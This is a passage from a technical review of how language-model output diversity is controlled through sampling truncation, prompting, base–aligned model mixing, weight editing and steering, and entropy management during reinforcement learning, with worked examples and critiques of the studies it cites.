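On six of the stable models, no truncation method clearly improved accuracy at temperature 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, and the upper confidence limit was 9 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. On the four fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation, every method improved accuracy at temperature 1.3. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, averaged over four levels of numerical precision, show how much the choice of method can matter.

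| Method | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 |
| Top-p 0.95, after temperature | 51.3 | 46.0 | 16.0 |
| Top-k, 40 tokens | 51.2 | 43.3 | 26.8 |
| Top-p 0.95, before temperature | 50.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Min-p 0.05, after temperature | 51.2 | 50.8 | 39.5 |
| Min-p 0.05, before temperature | 51.2 | 50.2 | 43.5 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |

Top-p worked far better at temperature 1.3 when it was applied before the temperature change. In the distribution with 10,000 rare tokens, for example, the top token has probability 0.99 before the change, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only that token. After the change to 1.3, the top token has only 0.80, and top-p must keep about 7,500 rare tokens as well to reach 0.95. Min-p would keep only the top token in either order. Software differs in which step it applies first, so two operators with identical settings may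 sample from very different distributions.

At temperature 0, the same model scored 54.0, better than any row of the table. An operator who needs one correct answer has no reason to sample at 1.3 and then use truncation to recover accuracy. Truncation is more useful when the task needs the variety of a higher temperature, but La Rosa didn't measure variety.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced min-p, reported that it improved accuracy on GSM8K and made high-temperature text more coherent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch challenged these claims in a 2025 paper, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. According to La Rosa's summary of their reanalysis, min-p's gains were indistinguishable from those of the other samplers when they tried the same number of settings for each.

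A fair comparison of samplers tries the same number of settings for each, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Suppose two samplers have the same true accuracy at every setting, and each measurement has a standard error of one point. If one sampler is tested at 20 settings and the other at three, their best results will overestimate the true accuracy by about 1.9 and 0.8 points on average. The sampler tested at more settings would therefore appear about a point more accurate than the other.

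La Rosa considers min-p's reported gains real but limited to temperatures high enough to degrade the model's output. The original tests used temperatures of 1.5 to 3. La Rosa's finding is compatible with the critics' result, because La Rosa compared each method with no truncation, while the critics compared the methods with one another. Truncation can improve output at high temperatures even if min-p isn't the best truncation method.

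The table for Llama-3.1-8B supports that reading. At temperature 1.3, min-p beat top-p by 23.5 points when truncation came after the temperature change, but by only 6 when truncation came first. Much of min-p's apparent advantage came from the order of operations. Min-p is a sensible default for software that applies temperature first, but little evidence supports switching to it at ordinary temperatures.

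### Samplers that respond to concentration

Fixed settings apply the same rule at every token, although concentration changes from one token to the next. Other samplers measure concentration during generation and adjust the rule accordingly.

Mirostat, by Basu and colleagues, works like a thermostat. The operator chooses a target surprise and a learning rate, and the sampler then repeats four steps:

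1. Remove tokens whose surprise is above the current limit.
2. Draw a token from the rest and record its surprise.
3. Subtract the target from that surprise.
4. Multiply the difference by the learning rate and subtract the result from the limit.

With a target of 2 nats, a learning rate of 0.1 and a limit of 4, drawing a token with a surprise of 3 lowers the limit to 3.9. The original version uses the limit to choose how many tokens to keep, assuming that probabilities fall off with rank as word frequencies do. A fixed target suits text whose natural surprise is roughly constant, but it works badly for factual answers because a run of near-certain tokens keeps raising the limit until unlikely tokens are allowed.

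Eta-sampling uses entropy to relax a fixed cut-off. Tan and colleagues describe the cut-off as the smaller of two numbers:

cut-off = min(ε, α × exp(−H))

With ε at 0.0009 and α at 0.03, eta-sampling lowers its cut-off below ε only when the effective number of next tokens exceeds 33. At more concentrated steps, the cut-off stays at 0.0009, which would keep all 300 rare tokens in distribution B.

Entropy-based dynamic temperature (EDT) changes the temperature at each step according to the entropy. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) compared EDT with top-k, top-p, min-p and a fixed probability cut-off on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell as variety rose, mostly along the same curve for every method, and no method was clearly best.

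### Collision probability as a cut-off

Temperature is the only setting in p-less sampling. At each step, the method calculates the collision probability C, the chance that two draws would give the same token, and keeps only tokens whose probability is at least C. For the opening of a story, with "The" at 0.30, "Once" at 0.20 and "It" at 0.15, C is 0.18. P-less therefore keeps "The" and "Once" and reduces the effective number of options from 6.5 to 2.0.

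The p-less rule is so strict that it always picks the top token when that token's probability is above 0.5, because no other token can then reach C. In distribution A, it picks the top token at any temperature, because the three equally likely runners-up always stay below C. For the story opening, it admits only one more word even at a temperature of 2.

That strictness explains the results well. Tan and colleagues tested three models at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 and averaged accuracy over the range. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B averaged 0.56 with p-less, 0.52 with min-p and 0.44 with top-p. With Llama-3-70B, the figures were 0.93, 0.92 and 0.87. These averages favor methods that stay accurate at temperatures few people use.

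An automatic judge compared stories from each sampler with stories from untruncated sampling at temperature 1. With Llama-2-7B at temperature 2, p-less won 66% of comparisons, min-p won 49% and top-p won none. But at temperature 1, top-p won 62% and p-less won 55%.

On one set of science questions, p-less scored 0.63 for varied phrasing at temperature 0.5 and 0.64 at temperature 2. Raising the temperature did little harm to the text, so p-less is a good safeguard when someone else has set the temperature too high. It is a poor choice for an operator who wants more spread, because the higher temperature hardly varied the text.

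### Limiting entropy and finding the tail

Top-H adds tokens in order of probability and stops before the entropy of the kept set exceeds a chosen fraction of the original entropy. With the fraction at 0.4, the limit for the story opening is 0.75 nats. "The" and "Once" together have an entropy of 0.67, and adding "It" would raise that to 1.06, so Top-H would keep the same two words as p-less. Unlike p-less, it lets the operator keep more tokens by raising the fraction.

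A different approach is to find where the plausible tokens end. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the raw scores and divide the drop after each one by its rank and by the full range of scores. They cut where the result is largest and apply temperature afterwards, so temperature doesn't affect which tokens are kept. At temperature 10, top-k, top-p and min-p scored close to zero on mathematics problems, while Min-k and top-nσ still worked. That is impressive but of little use in itself. La Rosa points out that in the same tests at temperature 1, top-k, top-p and min-p scored within a point of one another on GSM8K.

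Some newer methods have much weaker support. In *Top-b*, Halder and Dabre (2026) loosen min-p's threshold as entropy rises, but they tested this on only one model, which has 4 billion parameters.

### Looking ahead before choosing a token

All of these samplers judge a token by its own probability. Entropy-aligned decoding, which Ahmed and Singh (2026) call EPIC, also considers how uncertain the text would become after it. Their paper, *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, uses nearly the same adjustment as Cao and colleagues' impractical method but looks only a few tokens ahead:

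adjusted probability ∝ p × exp(−α × entropy of the next few tokens)

The method works as follows:

1. Choose α in advance by finding the value that best predicts a held-out set of texts.
2. At each step, add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every token's score. Picking the highest total is then equivalent to sampling.
3. Discard every token that is too far behind to win, whatever its future entropy.
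4. Estimate future entropy for the remaining tokens, starting with the most promising, and stop when none of the others can catch up.

Ahmed and Singh calculate that about four tokens per step need the full estimate, rather than the whole vocabulary. In their formula, a positive α always favours predictable continuations and a negative one always favours uncertain ones. The method therefore can't penalise repetition and gibberish at the same time, although they say it penalises both. Users have to choose α to correct whichever problem the model has on that task.

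A language-model judge preferred EPIC's stories to those from min-p 58% of the time, compared with 54% for top-k and 51% for top-p. EPIC's stories also overlapped less in wording than those from any of the truncation methods. Plain sampling at temperature 1.5 had the least overlap, but it won no comparisons because its text was almost always nonsense.

On GSM8K, EPIC scored 85.4%, against 79.3% at temperature 0 and 75.6% for the best of the other samplers. The reported scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 82, so the test probably had 82 problems and EPIC solved five more than temperature 0 did. The result is promising but too small to settle whether looking ahead improves reasoning.

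### Adapting truncation during training

*Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (Dia, 2026) adapts top-nσ to entropy. Its sampler, ANTS, sets the number of standard deviations to γ times the next-token entropy, within fixed limits, so it keeps more tokens at uncertain steps than at confident ones. For each output, a controller picks γ from ten values between 5 and 32 or switches truncation off. It favours the choices that have recently left the most entropy.

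Under that reward, switching truncation off always scores at least as well as any other choice, because removing the least likely tokens can never raise entropy. Over time, the controller should drift towards not truncating. Dia presents the option to truncate as a safeguard, added because training without it became unstable.

Dia used ANTS to generate a model's practice answers during reinforcement learning and compared the result with training on untruncated samples. The model had 33 billion parameters, with 4 billion active for each token. ANTS raised the average score on tests scored in percentages by 1.9 points when answers could be up to 8,000 tokens long, 3.8 points at 16,000 and 5.2 at 32,000. The model's rating on competitive programming problems was 59 points lower with ANTS at 8,000 tokens, but 230 points higher at 16,000 and 212 higher at 32,000.

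It makes sense that the benefit grows with length, since a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. But both the training and the sampler differed, so the results don't show that switching samplers on a finished model would give the same gain. Dia also didn't compare ANTS with ordinary top-nσ, so it's unclear whether adapting to entropy caused the improvement.

### Avoiding risk only where it matters

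Since entropy alone doesn't show which choices decide an answer, Troshin and colleagues measured their effect directly. At a given point in a correct solution, they tried alternative next tokens and completed each version at temperature 0. The sampling risk is the resulting loss of accuracy:

risk = accuracy with the top token − average accuracy with a sampled token

If the top token leads to the right answer and sampled tokens lead to it 60% of the time, the risk is 0.4. In one problem, the model was about to state the price of a pair of cleats. Choosing "20" led to the correct total, and choosing "30" led to a wrong one.

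Troshin and colleagues examined 100 correct solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, looking only at points where the most likely token was a whole number. A few of these points, which tended to have high entropy, accounted for most of the risk. The researchers then trained a small classifier to recognise risky points from the model's internal state. Their sampler takes the top token at those points and uses min-p everywhere else.

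The method gave more variety than min-p alone at the same accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. The advantage was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and larger above that. The classifier needs training problems with checkable answers, so the method doesn't extend easily to stories or advice, where nobody can identify which token was the mistake.

### Choosing a setting

The evidence favours measuring before changing anything, because the same setting can be harmless for one model and ruinous for another.

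1. Sample 50 or so outputs for each of several typical prompts at the current settings. Record the BF, the variety of content, the quality, and the share of outputs that hit the length limit or fail to give an answer in the requested form. If the spread suits the task, leave the settings alone.
2. If outputs are too varied or some are incoherent, look at the failures. For text that starts well and falls apart, add truncation before the temperature change. For sensible answers that disagree too much, lower the temperature, remembering that this raises log loss if the aim is to imitate human writing.
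3. If outputs are too alike, check whether useful alternatives have enough probability to be worth raising. To turn odds of r to 1 against an alternative into odds of s to 1, the temperature has to be ln r / ln s. Going from 100 to 1 to 30 to 1 takes a temperature of 1.35, which some models tolerate. Going from 1,000 to 1 to 10 to 1 takes a temperature of 3, and truncation strong enough to keep the text coherent would probably remove the alternative. In that case neither setting will help, and the operator needs to change the context or the model.
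4. If a higher temperature looks feasible, raise it in small steps with truncation applied first. Stop when more outputs run to the length limit or lose their required form. La Rosa treated a rise of 20 points in either problem between 0.7 and 1.3 as a sign of fragility. Neither check needs correct answers to compare against.
5. Repeat the original measurements on new outputs, and keep the change only if the content became more varied and the quality held up.

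## Changing the spread through context, model combination and internal steering

Temperature and truncation only reshape the probabilities a model already gives. An operator can get different probabilities without retraining by changing the context, combining two models, or altering the numbers inside one. Nudging and some kinds of prompt detail narrow the output distribution, while the other methods below aim to widen it.

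### Nudging a base model

Nudging makes a large base model write more like an aligned one by inserting words from a small aligned model. The base model generates the text, but whenever its top token has a low probability, the aligned model supplies one word before the base model continues. Fei and colleagues devised the method to improve quality. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* reports their finding that a small share of tokens from the aligned model could bring a base model's performance on a task close to an aligned model's.

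Yang and colleagues used nudging to study concentration instead. Llama-3-70B drafted the text and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the nudging words. They chose a much smaller model to supply these words so that any effect would come from the words themselves, not from a more capable model. The branching factor (BF) fell quickly on Just-Eval-Instruct, a set of general instructions, and more slowly but still substantially on MMLU exam questions. Most of the nudging words came early in the answer.

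This fits their proposal that alignment mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to low-entropy text that the base model could already produce. As expected if this is right, a few borrowed words were enough to make the base model produce such text.

### Whether the base model already had the narrow paths

Part of the fall in BF may come from the method itself, because the aligned model takes over at the steps where the base model is least certain. In the earlier example, one token in ten is an equal choice among ten options and the rest are certain, which gives a BF of 1.26. If the aligned model always supplies the same word at each uncertain step, the BF of the combined text is 1, even though the base model's predictions haven't changed. Measuring entropy only at the steps where the base model writes would remove this effect.

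The timing of the nudges supports Yang and colleagues' interpretation, because most came early and a low BF later in the answer therefore mostly reflects the base model's own predictions. But any clear opening might lower the later BF, whether or not it sounds like an aligned model. Forcing the base model to take its own top word at the same steps would be a useful control.

Even a perfect version of the experiment would show only that the base model has narrow paths and that a few words can reach them. It wouldn't show that training did nothing else. To find out how much each effect contributes, an analyst could compute three averages of next-token entropy and split the total fall in two:

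selection = H(base model on its own text) − H(base model on the aligned model's text)

sharpening = H(base model on the aligned model's text) − H(aligned model on its own text)

The fall in entropy has two parts, selection, which comes from writing text the base model already finds predictable, and sharpening, which comes from becoming more certain about the same text. If the three entropies were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2 nats (invented figures), selection would lower entropy by 0.8 nats and sharpening by 0.4, so the latent-path explanation would account for two-thirds of the fall.

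Asvin G. and Lindsey's results are some evidence for sharpening, because the aligned Llama model was more certain about its own answers and the base version wasn't, so the extra certainty must have come from training. But all the answers in that comparison came from aligned models, so it doesn't show how large the effect of selection is. The latent-path hypothesis probably explains part of the narrowing, but nobody has measured whether that part is larger than the rest.

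### More detail in the prompt

Yang and colleagues found that making prompts more detailed had no consistent effect on the spread of outputs across tasks and models. In news writing, BF generally fell as they gave the model more of an article, 15 words at a time. But when the model had to write about a topic without using certain words, BF rose as they lengthened the list of banned words.

They suggest that models have trouble processing negation. A simpler explanation may be that a ban removes likely words and leaves the model with a more even choice among the rest. In distribution A (one token at 0.7 and three at 0.1), banning the top token leaves three equally likely ones and raises the effective number of options from 2.56 to 3. In distribution B, which has 300 rare tokens instead of three, the same ban raises it from 10.2 to 300. Banning one of A's unlikely tokens instead lowers the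 number to 1.98. The banned words in the experiment belonged to the topic the model had to write about, so many of them would have been likely choices. The two explanations could both be true, and comparing bans on likely and unlikely words would help separate them.

Extra text can therefore narrow or widen the spread of outputs, depending on what it does. Facts and format requirements that settle a question usually leave fewer options, while a ban or unexpected news can open up new ones.

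### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling widens the output by moving the random choice outside the model. The prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program then draws one of the five. Zhang and colleagues based the method on the idea that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. Such a model would keep giving the same joke if asked for one, but its most typical response to a request for five is a list of different jokes. They argue that also asking for probabilities brings the list closer to the variety the model learned in pretraining.

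In the paper's example, a direct prompt returned the same joke about a mugged cup of coffee five times. Verbalized sampling returned five different jokes, with stated probabilities of 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.07. These add up to 0.62, so the program has to rescale them to sum to 1 before drawing a joke. The effective number of jokes is then 4.8, compared with 1 for the direct prompt.

That figure is for one list. If the model wrote the same list for every user, the whole audience would see only five jokes, and two users would get the same one 22% of the time. The next-token distributions could also be as concentrated as before, because the method doesn't require any single step to be uncertain. BF is therefore the wrong measure of whether the method worked. A better test is to draw one answer from each of many calls and compare their content.

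Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. For creative writing, they report that the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Quality fell when they asked for too many answers in one call, so they asked for five in creative tasks. An operator can adjust the spread by asking only for answers below a stated probability.

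Each method produced the same total number of answers, with one per call for direct prompting and several per call for verbalized sampling. Answers within a list differ partly because the model can see the earlier ones, which favours verbalized sampling when pooled answers are compared. The size of this advantage depends on the number of lists. With two lists of five, 20 of the 45 possible pairs of answers come from the same list, compared with 60 of 435 for six lists of five.

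The theory behind the method assumes that raters prefer familiar text, and Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption. They used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of rated responses. The answers in each pair were to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on familiarity, α in the earlier formula, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

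This is good evidence that the preference exists but weaker evidence that it is strong enough to cause collapse. The test used log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If "per token" means averaged over the answer, a weight of 0.57 equals only about 0.003 per nat of the whole answer's log-likelihood for a 200-token answer, so the formula can't use the estimate without converting it first.

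### Whether the probabilities help

An operator could also just ask for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two kinds of request on simple questions with many acceptable answers, measuring the share of those answers each model covered. It left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because that method performed about the same as or worse than asking for all the answers. The table shows coverage when models could list up to 100 answers.

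| Model | Where the instruction went | All answers | All answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B | System prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | System prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four rows and hurt in the other. For both models, the original wording of verbalized sampling, placed in the system prompt, covered less than a plain request in the ordinary prompt. The gap was 15 percentage points for GPT-4o. Where the instruction goes seems to matter at least as much as the probabilities, although covering a list of known answers is a different task from writing varied stories.

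The probabilities should matter most when the outputs have to follow a stated distribution. Arabi and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using families of distributions not used in training. It reduced the median excess distance from the target by only 12%, from 0.589 to 0.518, which is unsurprising given how inaccurate this model's written probabilities were. The model is very small by current standards, and Zhang and colleagues found that stronger models benefit more, so this result may not apply to stronger models.

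If variety is the only goal, asking the model for a plain list of answers is the sensible first attempt. This works through any service that returns text, and it changes what the answers are about as well as their wording.

### Switching between a base model and an aligned one

Like nudging, base–aligned collaboration (BACo) combines a base model with an aligned one, but it is designed to keep the base model's variety. A simple rule, called a router, determines which model supplies each token. One router uses the base model when that model's top probability is below a threshold, and another does so when its entropy is above a threshold. Other routers use the aligned model when its top token is punctuation or a function word such as "and". The system switches models only at word boundaries because the two may split a word into tokens differently.

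The probability router is almost the opposite of nudging. The table shows both rules applied to the two prompts from the start of the report, assuming a threshold of 0.5.

| Prompt | Base model's top probability | Nudging uses | BACo uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | 0.97 | Base model | Aligned model |
| "Write the first line of a story" | 0.30 | Aligned model | Base model |

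Both models would probably write "Paris" for the capital, so it matters little which one is used. For the story, nudging uses the aligned model's most likely opening, while BACo draws from the base model's wider range and can let the aligned model continue once the text becomes predictable. Raising BACo's threshold makes the base model write more of the text, which lets the operator trade quality for variety.

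A pilot test showed how much the two models differ. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended chat prompts, grouped the answers by meaning and scored them with a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences.

| Model | Distinct meanings in ten answers | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.58 | 7.62 |

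*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* reports a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality for its best router over the other methods, which included changing the temperature, paraphrasing the prompt and nudging. The main experiments tested two model pairs from the Llama-3 and OLMo-2 families on instructions, dialogue and creative writing, using 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. The gains were larger on measures of meaning, so the outputs varied in content as well as wording. Human judgements were consistent with these results.

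A router that chose between the models at random achieved 19.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from mixing the models, and the rules based on uncertainty or word type added little on average. An operator could reasonably start with the simplest router. The joint figure also doesn't show how much quality is lost at a particular setting, so diversity and quality need to be measured separately at each threshold.

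BACo needs both models in memory, and developers of closed models seldom release the base version. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* describes a related method, Switch Generation, in which the models alternate by segment instead of by token. The method leaves the original models unchanged but requires training a third model, using the outcomes of earlier choices, to pick which of them writes the next segment.

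### Editing weights and steering activations

The remaining methods work inside a single model. Its weights are the fixed numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, edit the weights as follows:

1. Run the model on ten creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and ten that call for a conventional response, such as "Be precise".
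2. Score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations that pass through it, and add up the scores over each set of prompts.
3. Select the weights that score near the top on the creative prompts but not on the conventional ones.
4. Multiply the selected weights by a number slightly or substantially above 1.

They compared weight editing with activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the activations as the model generates text. They computed this vector by subtracting the average activations for a model's least varied responses from the average for its most varied ones. Activation steering therefore needs example responses scored for variety, while weight editing needs only the prompts.

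In the main test, six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had to name ten nouns as different from one another as possible. Without intervention, the models often repeated a few words, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common in all three model families. In two further tests, the models had to give unusual uses for an object and come up with a game-show challenge, and the researchers measured how similar each model's answers were in meaning.

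| Measure | No intervention | Activation steering | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten commonest nouns | 25.5% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the entropy of the nouns | | 0.40 nats | 0.59 nats |
| Fall in similarity, unusual uses | | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Fall in similarity, game-show challenges | | 3.0% | 5.5% |

Weight editing cut the share of the ten most common nouns by 10.2 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues recalculated the top ten for each method, so this figure accounts for any new favourites that replaced old ones. They describe the entropy gain as about 10%, but it means the effective number of nouns grew by a factor of 1.8. For activation steering, the factor is 1.5.

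The gain on the first test was more than a change of wording, because different nouns have different meanings. But the gains in longer answers were much smaller. Similarity between whole answers fell by only 2% to 7%, which suggests that most of the underlying ideas stayed close to the originals.

Weight editing and activation steering performed about equally on the noun test itself. Compared with scores from 9,297 people, weight editing put the models at the 94.1st percentile on average, activation steering at the 93.9th, and prompting with creative examples at the 87.9th. Schapiro and colleagues chose the best of at least 96 settings for each model's weight edit but tried only eight strengths of activation steering, so weight editing's small lead may be due to the larger search.

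### What the extra variety costs

The two longer tests are more informative because Schapiro and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen on the noun test. They recruited 720 people to rate the answers. Weight editing raised the originality of the unusual uses by 0.36 standard deviations on average, enough for an edited answer to be rated above an unedited one about 60% of the time. It raised the originality of the game-show challenges by 0.40. Activation steering reduced the similarity of the unusual uses more than weight editing did, but it didn't reliably improve the ratings, so more varied answers aren't always rated as more original.

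The edited models' suggestions were also less useful. One of the most highly rated suggestions was to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages, which scored well for surprise but below average for usefulness. Originality and usefulness were also negatively correlated in unedited answers (−0.49). On a combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness, the edited models scored 15.2% higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

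Weight editing also lowered accuracy on MMLU by 3.1 points on average. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by not editing any weight that scored highly on a sample of MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of edited weights, but accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They conclude that creative and factual abilities share the same weights, but acknowledge that their scoring method may explain the result. That possibility deserves as much attention, because a score based on size and activity doesn't measure what would happen if a weight changed.

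A weight edit affects every request the model handles, including factual ones. An operator who wants the effect only for fiction or brainstorming can run a separate edited copy for those requests, or use activation steering, which the software can turn on or off for each request.

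## Controlling concentration during training

Developers can also change the spread by training the model further, and reinforcement learning (RL) usually reduces it. Next-token entropy tends to fall during RL, and a fall towards zero is called entropy collapse. The model then writes nearly the same answers every time, which leaves RL few different answers to reinforce. Most research on entropy collapse covers mathematics, code and tool use, where a program can check the answers.

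### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

GRPO, a common RL method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. High-scoring answers therefore come up more often in the next batch, where they can be reinforced again.

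The effect on entropy depends on how likely the sampled token already was. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, start from the change that one update makes to the raw score of each option i:

change in score = step size × advantage × (sᵢ − pᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 for the option the model sampled and 0 for the others. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.802 nats. The model samples the first one and succeeds. With an advantage of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the three scores change by +0.03, −0.02 and −0.01. The probabilities become 0.710, 0.193 and 0.097, and the entropy falls to 0.788.

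| Option that succeeds | Its probability before | Its probability after | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.710 | −0.014 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.224 | +0.032 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.114 | +0.032 |

A failure with an advantage of −1 has roughly the opposite effect in each row.

Reinforcing the first option changes entropy the least, but the model samples that option 70% of the time, so the three effects almost cancel on average. Luo and colleagues prove that the effects cancel for any distribution when the steps are very small. Entropy falls because the answers a model favours tend to be correct. If correctness were unrelated to probability, entropy would barely change. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base, which consistently gave higher probability to answers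 with positive advantages than to answers with negative ones.

*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the average change over everything the model might sample:

change in entropy ≈ −step size × Cov(ln p, p × advantage)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. In the example, if only the first option is correct and the advantage is the score minus the average, the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, and one step lowers entropy by about 0.010 on average. If only the second option is correct, a step raises entropy by about 0.007. Entropy keeps rising until the second option is likely enough that rewarding it lowers entropy. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a similar formula for another update rule, with the covariance between ln p and the advantage alone.

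These formulas assume that training can adjust each option's score separately, which isn't true of a network whose weights affect every token. Li and colleagues drop that assumption and find the same tendency, provided the sampled answer was already likely enough.

Training several times on the same batch of answers may make entropy fall faster. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin et al., 2026) found that entropy fell by nearly 90% under GRPO with two passes through each batch, and by considerably less under a method that made one update per fresh batch. But *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2026) found that entropy dropped from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps, whether training made eight updates per batch or one. Using fresh answers for each update therefore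 does not always prevent collapse.

### A logged collapse and four attempts to stop it

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions with a search engine. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, which reduced the effective number of next tokens from 1.21 to 1.07. Verma logged the endpoints and interpolated the curve between them, so we can't tell from the figures whether the fall was steady or sudden.

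According to Verma, the answers in each group became so alike that they earned the same reward, and learning stalled. A group like this gives GRPO no learning signal because every advantage is zero. Suppose a group has eight independent answers, each either right or wrong. If the model is right half the time, all eight get the same score in fewer than 1% of groups. If it is right 95% of the time, or only 5% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups. A missing learning signal can therefore mean that the model has mastered the prompt or that it usually gets it wrong.

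Versions two and three added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for less concentrated outputs. Verma found no setting that worked. With a small bonus, entropy collapsed as before, and a large one made the model write incoherent text.

Version four changed the clipping. When training reuses a batch, clipping removes the reward for raising a token's probability beyond a set proportion, often 20%. A token at 0.50 can rise to 0.60, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clip-Higher, part of a method called DAPO, raises the upper limit to 28%, so unlikely tokens can rise slightly more. Xu and colleagues confirmed that most of the tokens held back by the upper limit would have raised entropy. In Verma's run, Clip-Higher delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

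The fifth version used Clip-Cov, which leaves out of the update a few of the tokens that have both high probability and high advantage. Verma set the fraction left out to 0.0002, or two tokens in every 10,000. Entropy oscillated in shrinking swings as it drifted from about 0.73 towards 0.64. Even 0.64 is more than three times version one's starting entropy, so no single entropy level is the healthy one, even across versions of the same agent.

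### The relation between entropy and reward

Clip-Cov comes from Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They fitted a curve to the reward R and the entropy H over the course of training:

R = b − a × exp(H)

The constants a and b come from the fit. Since exp(H) is the effective number of next tokens, reward rises linearly as that number falls. The number can't fall below 1, so the curve predicts a maximum reward of b − a. If Verma's first run had followed such a curve, it would have achieved 65% of the available improvement by step 250, because the effective number had fallen 65% of the way from 1.21 to 1.

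"The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models" attributes the fall in entropy during training to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. Its two remedies act on the tokens where this covariance is highest. Clip-Cov drops some of those tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities.

The curve describes runs in which nobody intervened to hold entropy up. It doesn't follow that lowering entropy by other means would raise reward, or that a model with more entropy must have learned less. Petrenko and colleagues compared different runs and found the opposite pattern, with models that had more entropy over the whole of training scoring higher on new tasks. Both patterns can hold at once, because reward can rise as entropy falls within each run, and a run that loses less entropy for each gain in reward can improve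 further. But the runs Petrenko and colleagues compared used different algorithms, which could have affected entropy and accuracy separately.

### Training on the uncertain tokens

Average entropy hides large differences between tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens in Qwen3-8B's solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% exceeded 0.672 nats, which corresponds to about two effective options. The highest-entropy tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait". The lowest-entropy tokens were word endings and pieces of code or formulas. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports a similar pattern and also finds that models tend to check and correct themselves where entropy is high.

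Wang and colleagues then trained base models with updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table shows the change in score compared with training on every token.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | About the same | About the same |
| Qwen3-14B | +5.21 | +4.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | +7.71 | +11.04 |

Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the largest gain is about three. Using 10% or 50% of the tokens gave lower entropy and worse results than using 20%.

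Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked badly. That result is not very informative, because the formula for the change in score gives near-certain tokens very small updates. If a token has a probability of 0.999, sampling it changes its score by only a thousandth of the step size times the advantage. The gain from leaving those tokens out is more surprising. It suggests that their small updates do some harm when added together, and Wang and colleagues propose that they hinder exploration.

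RL also mostly kept the base model's pattern of uncertainty. After 1,360 steps, Qwen3-14B shared 87% of its high-entropy positions with the base model. Training mainly changed how uncertain the model was at those positions.

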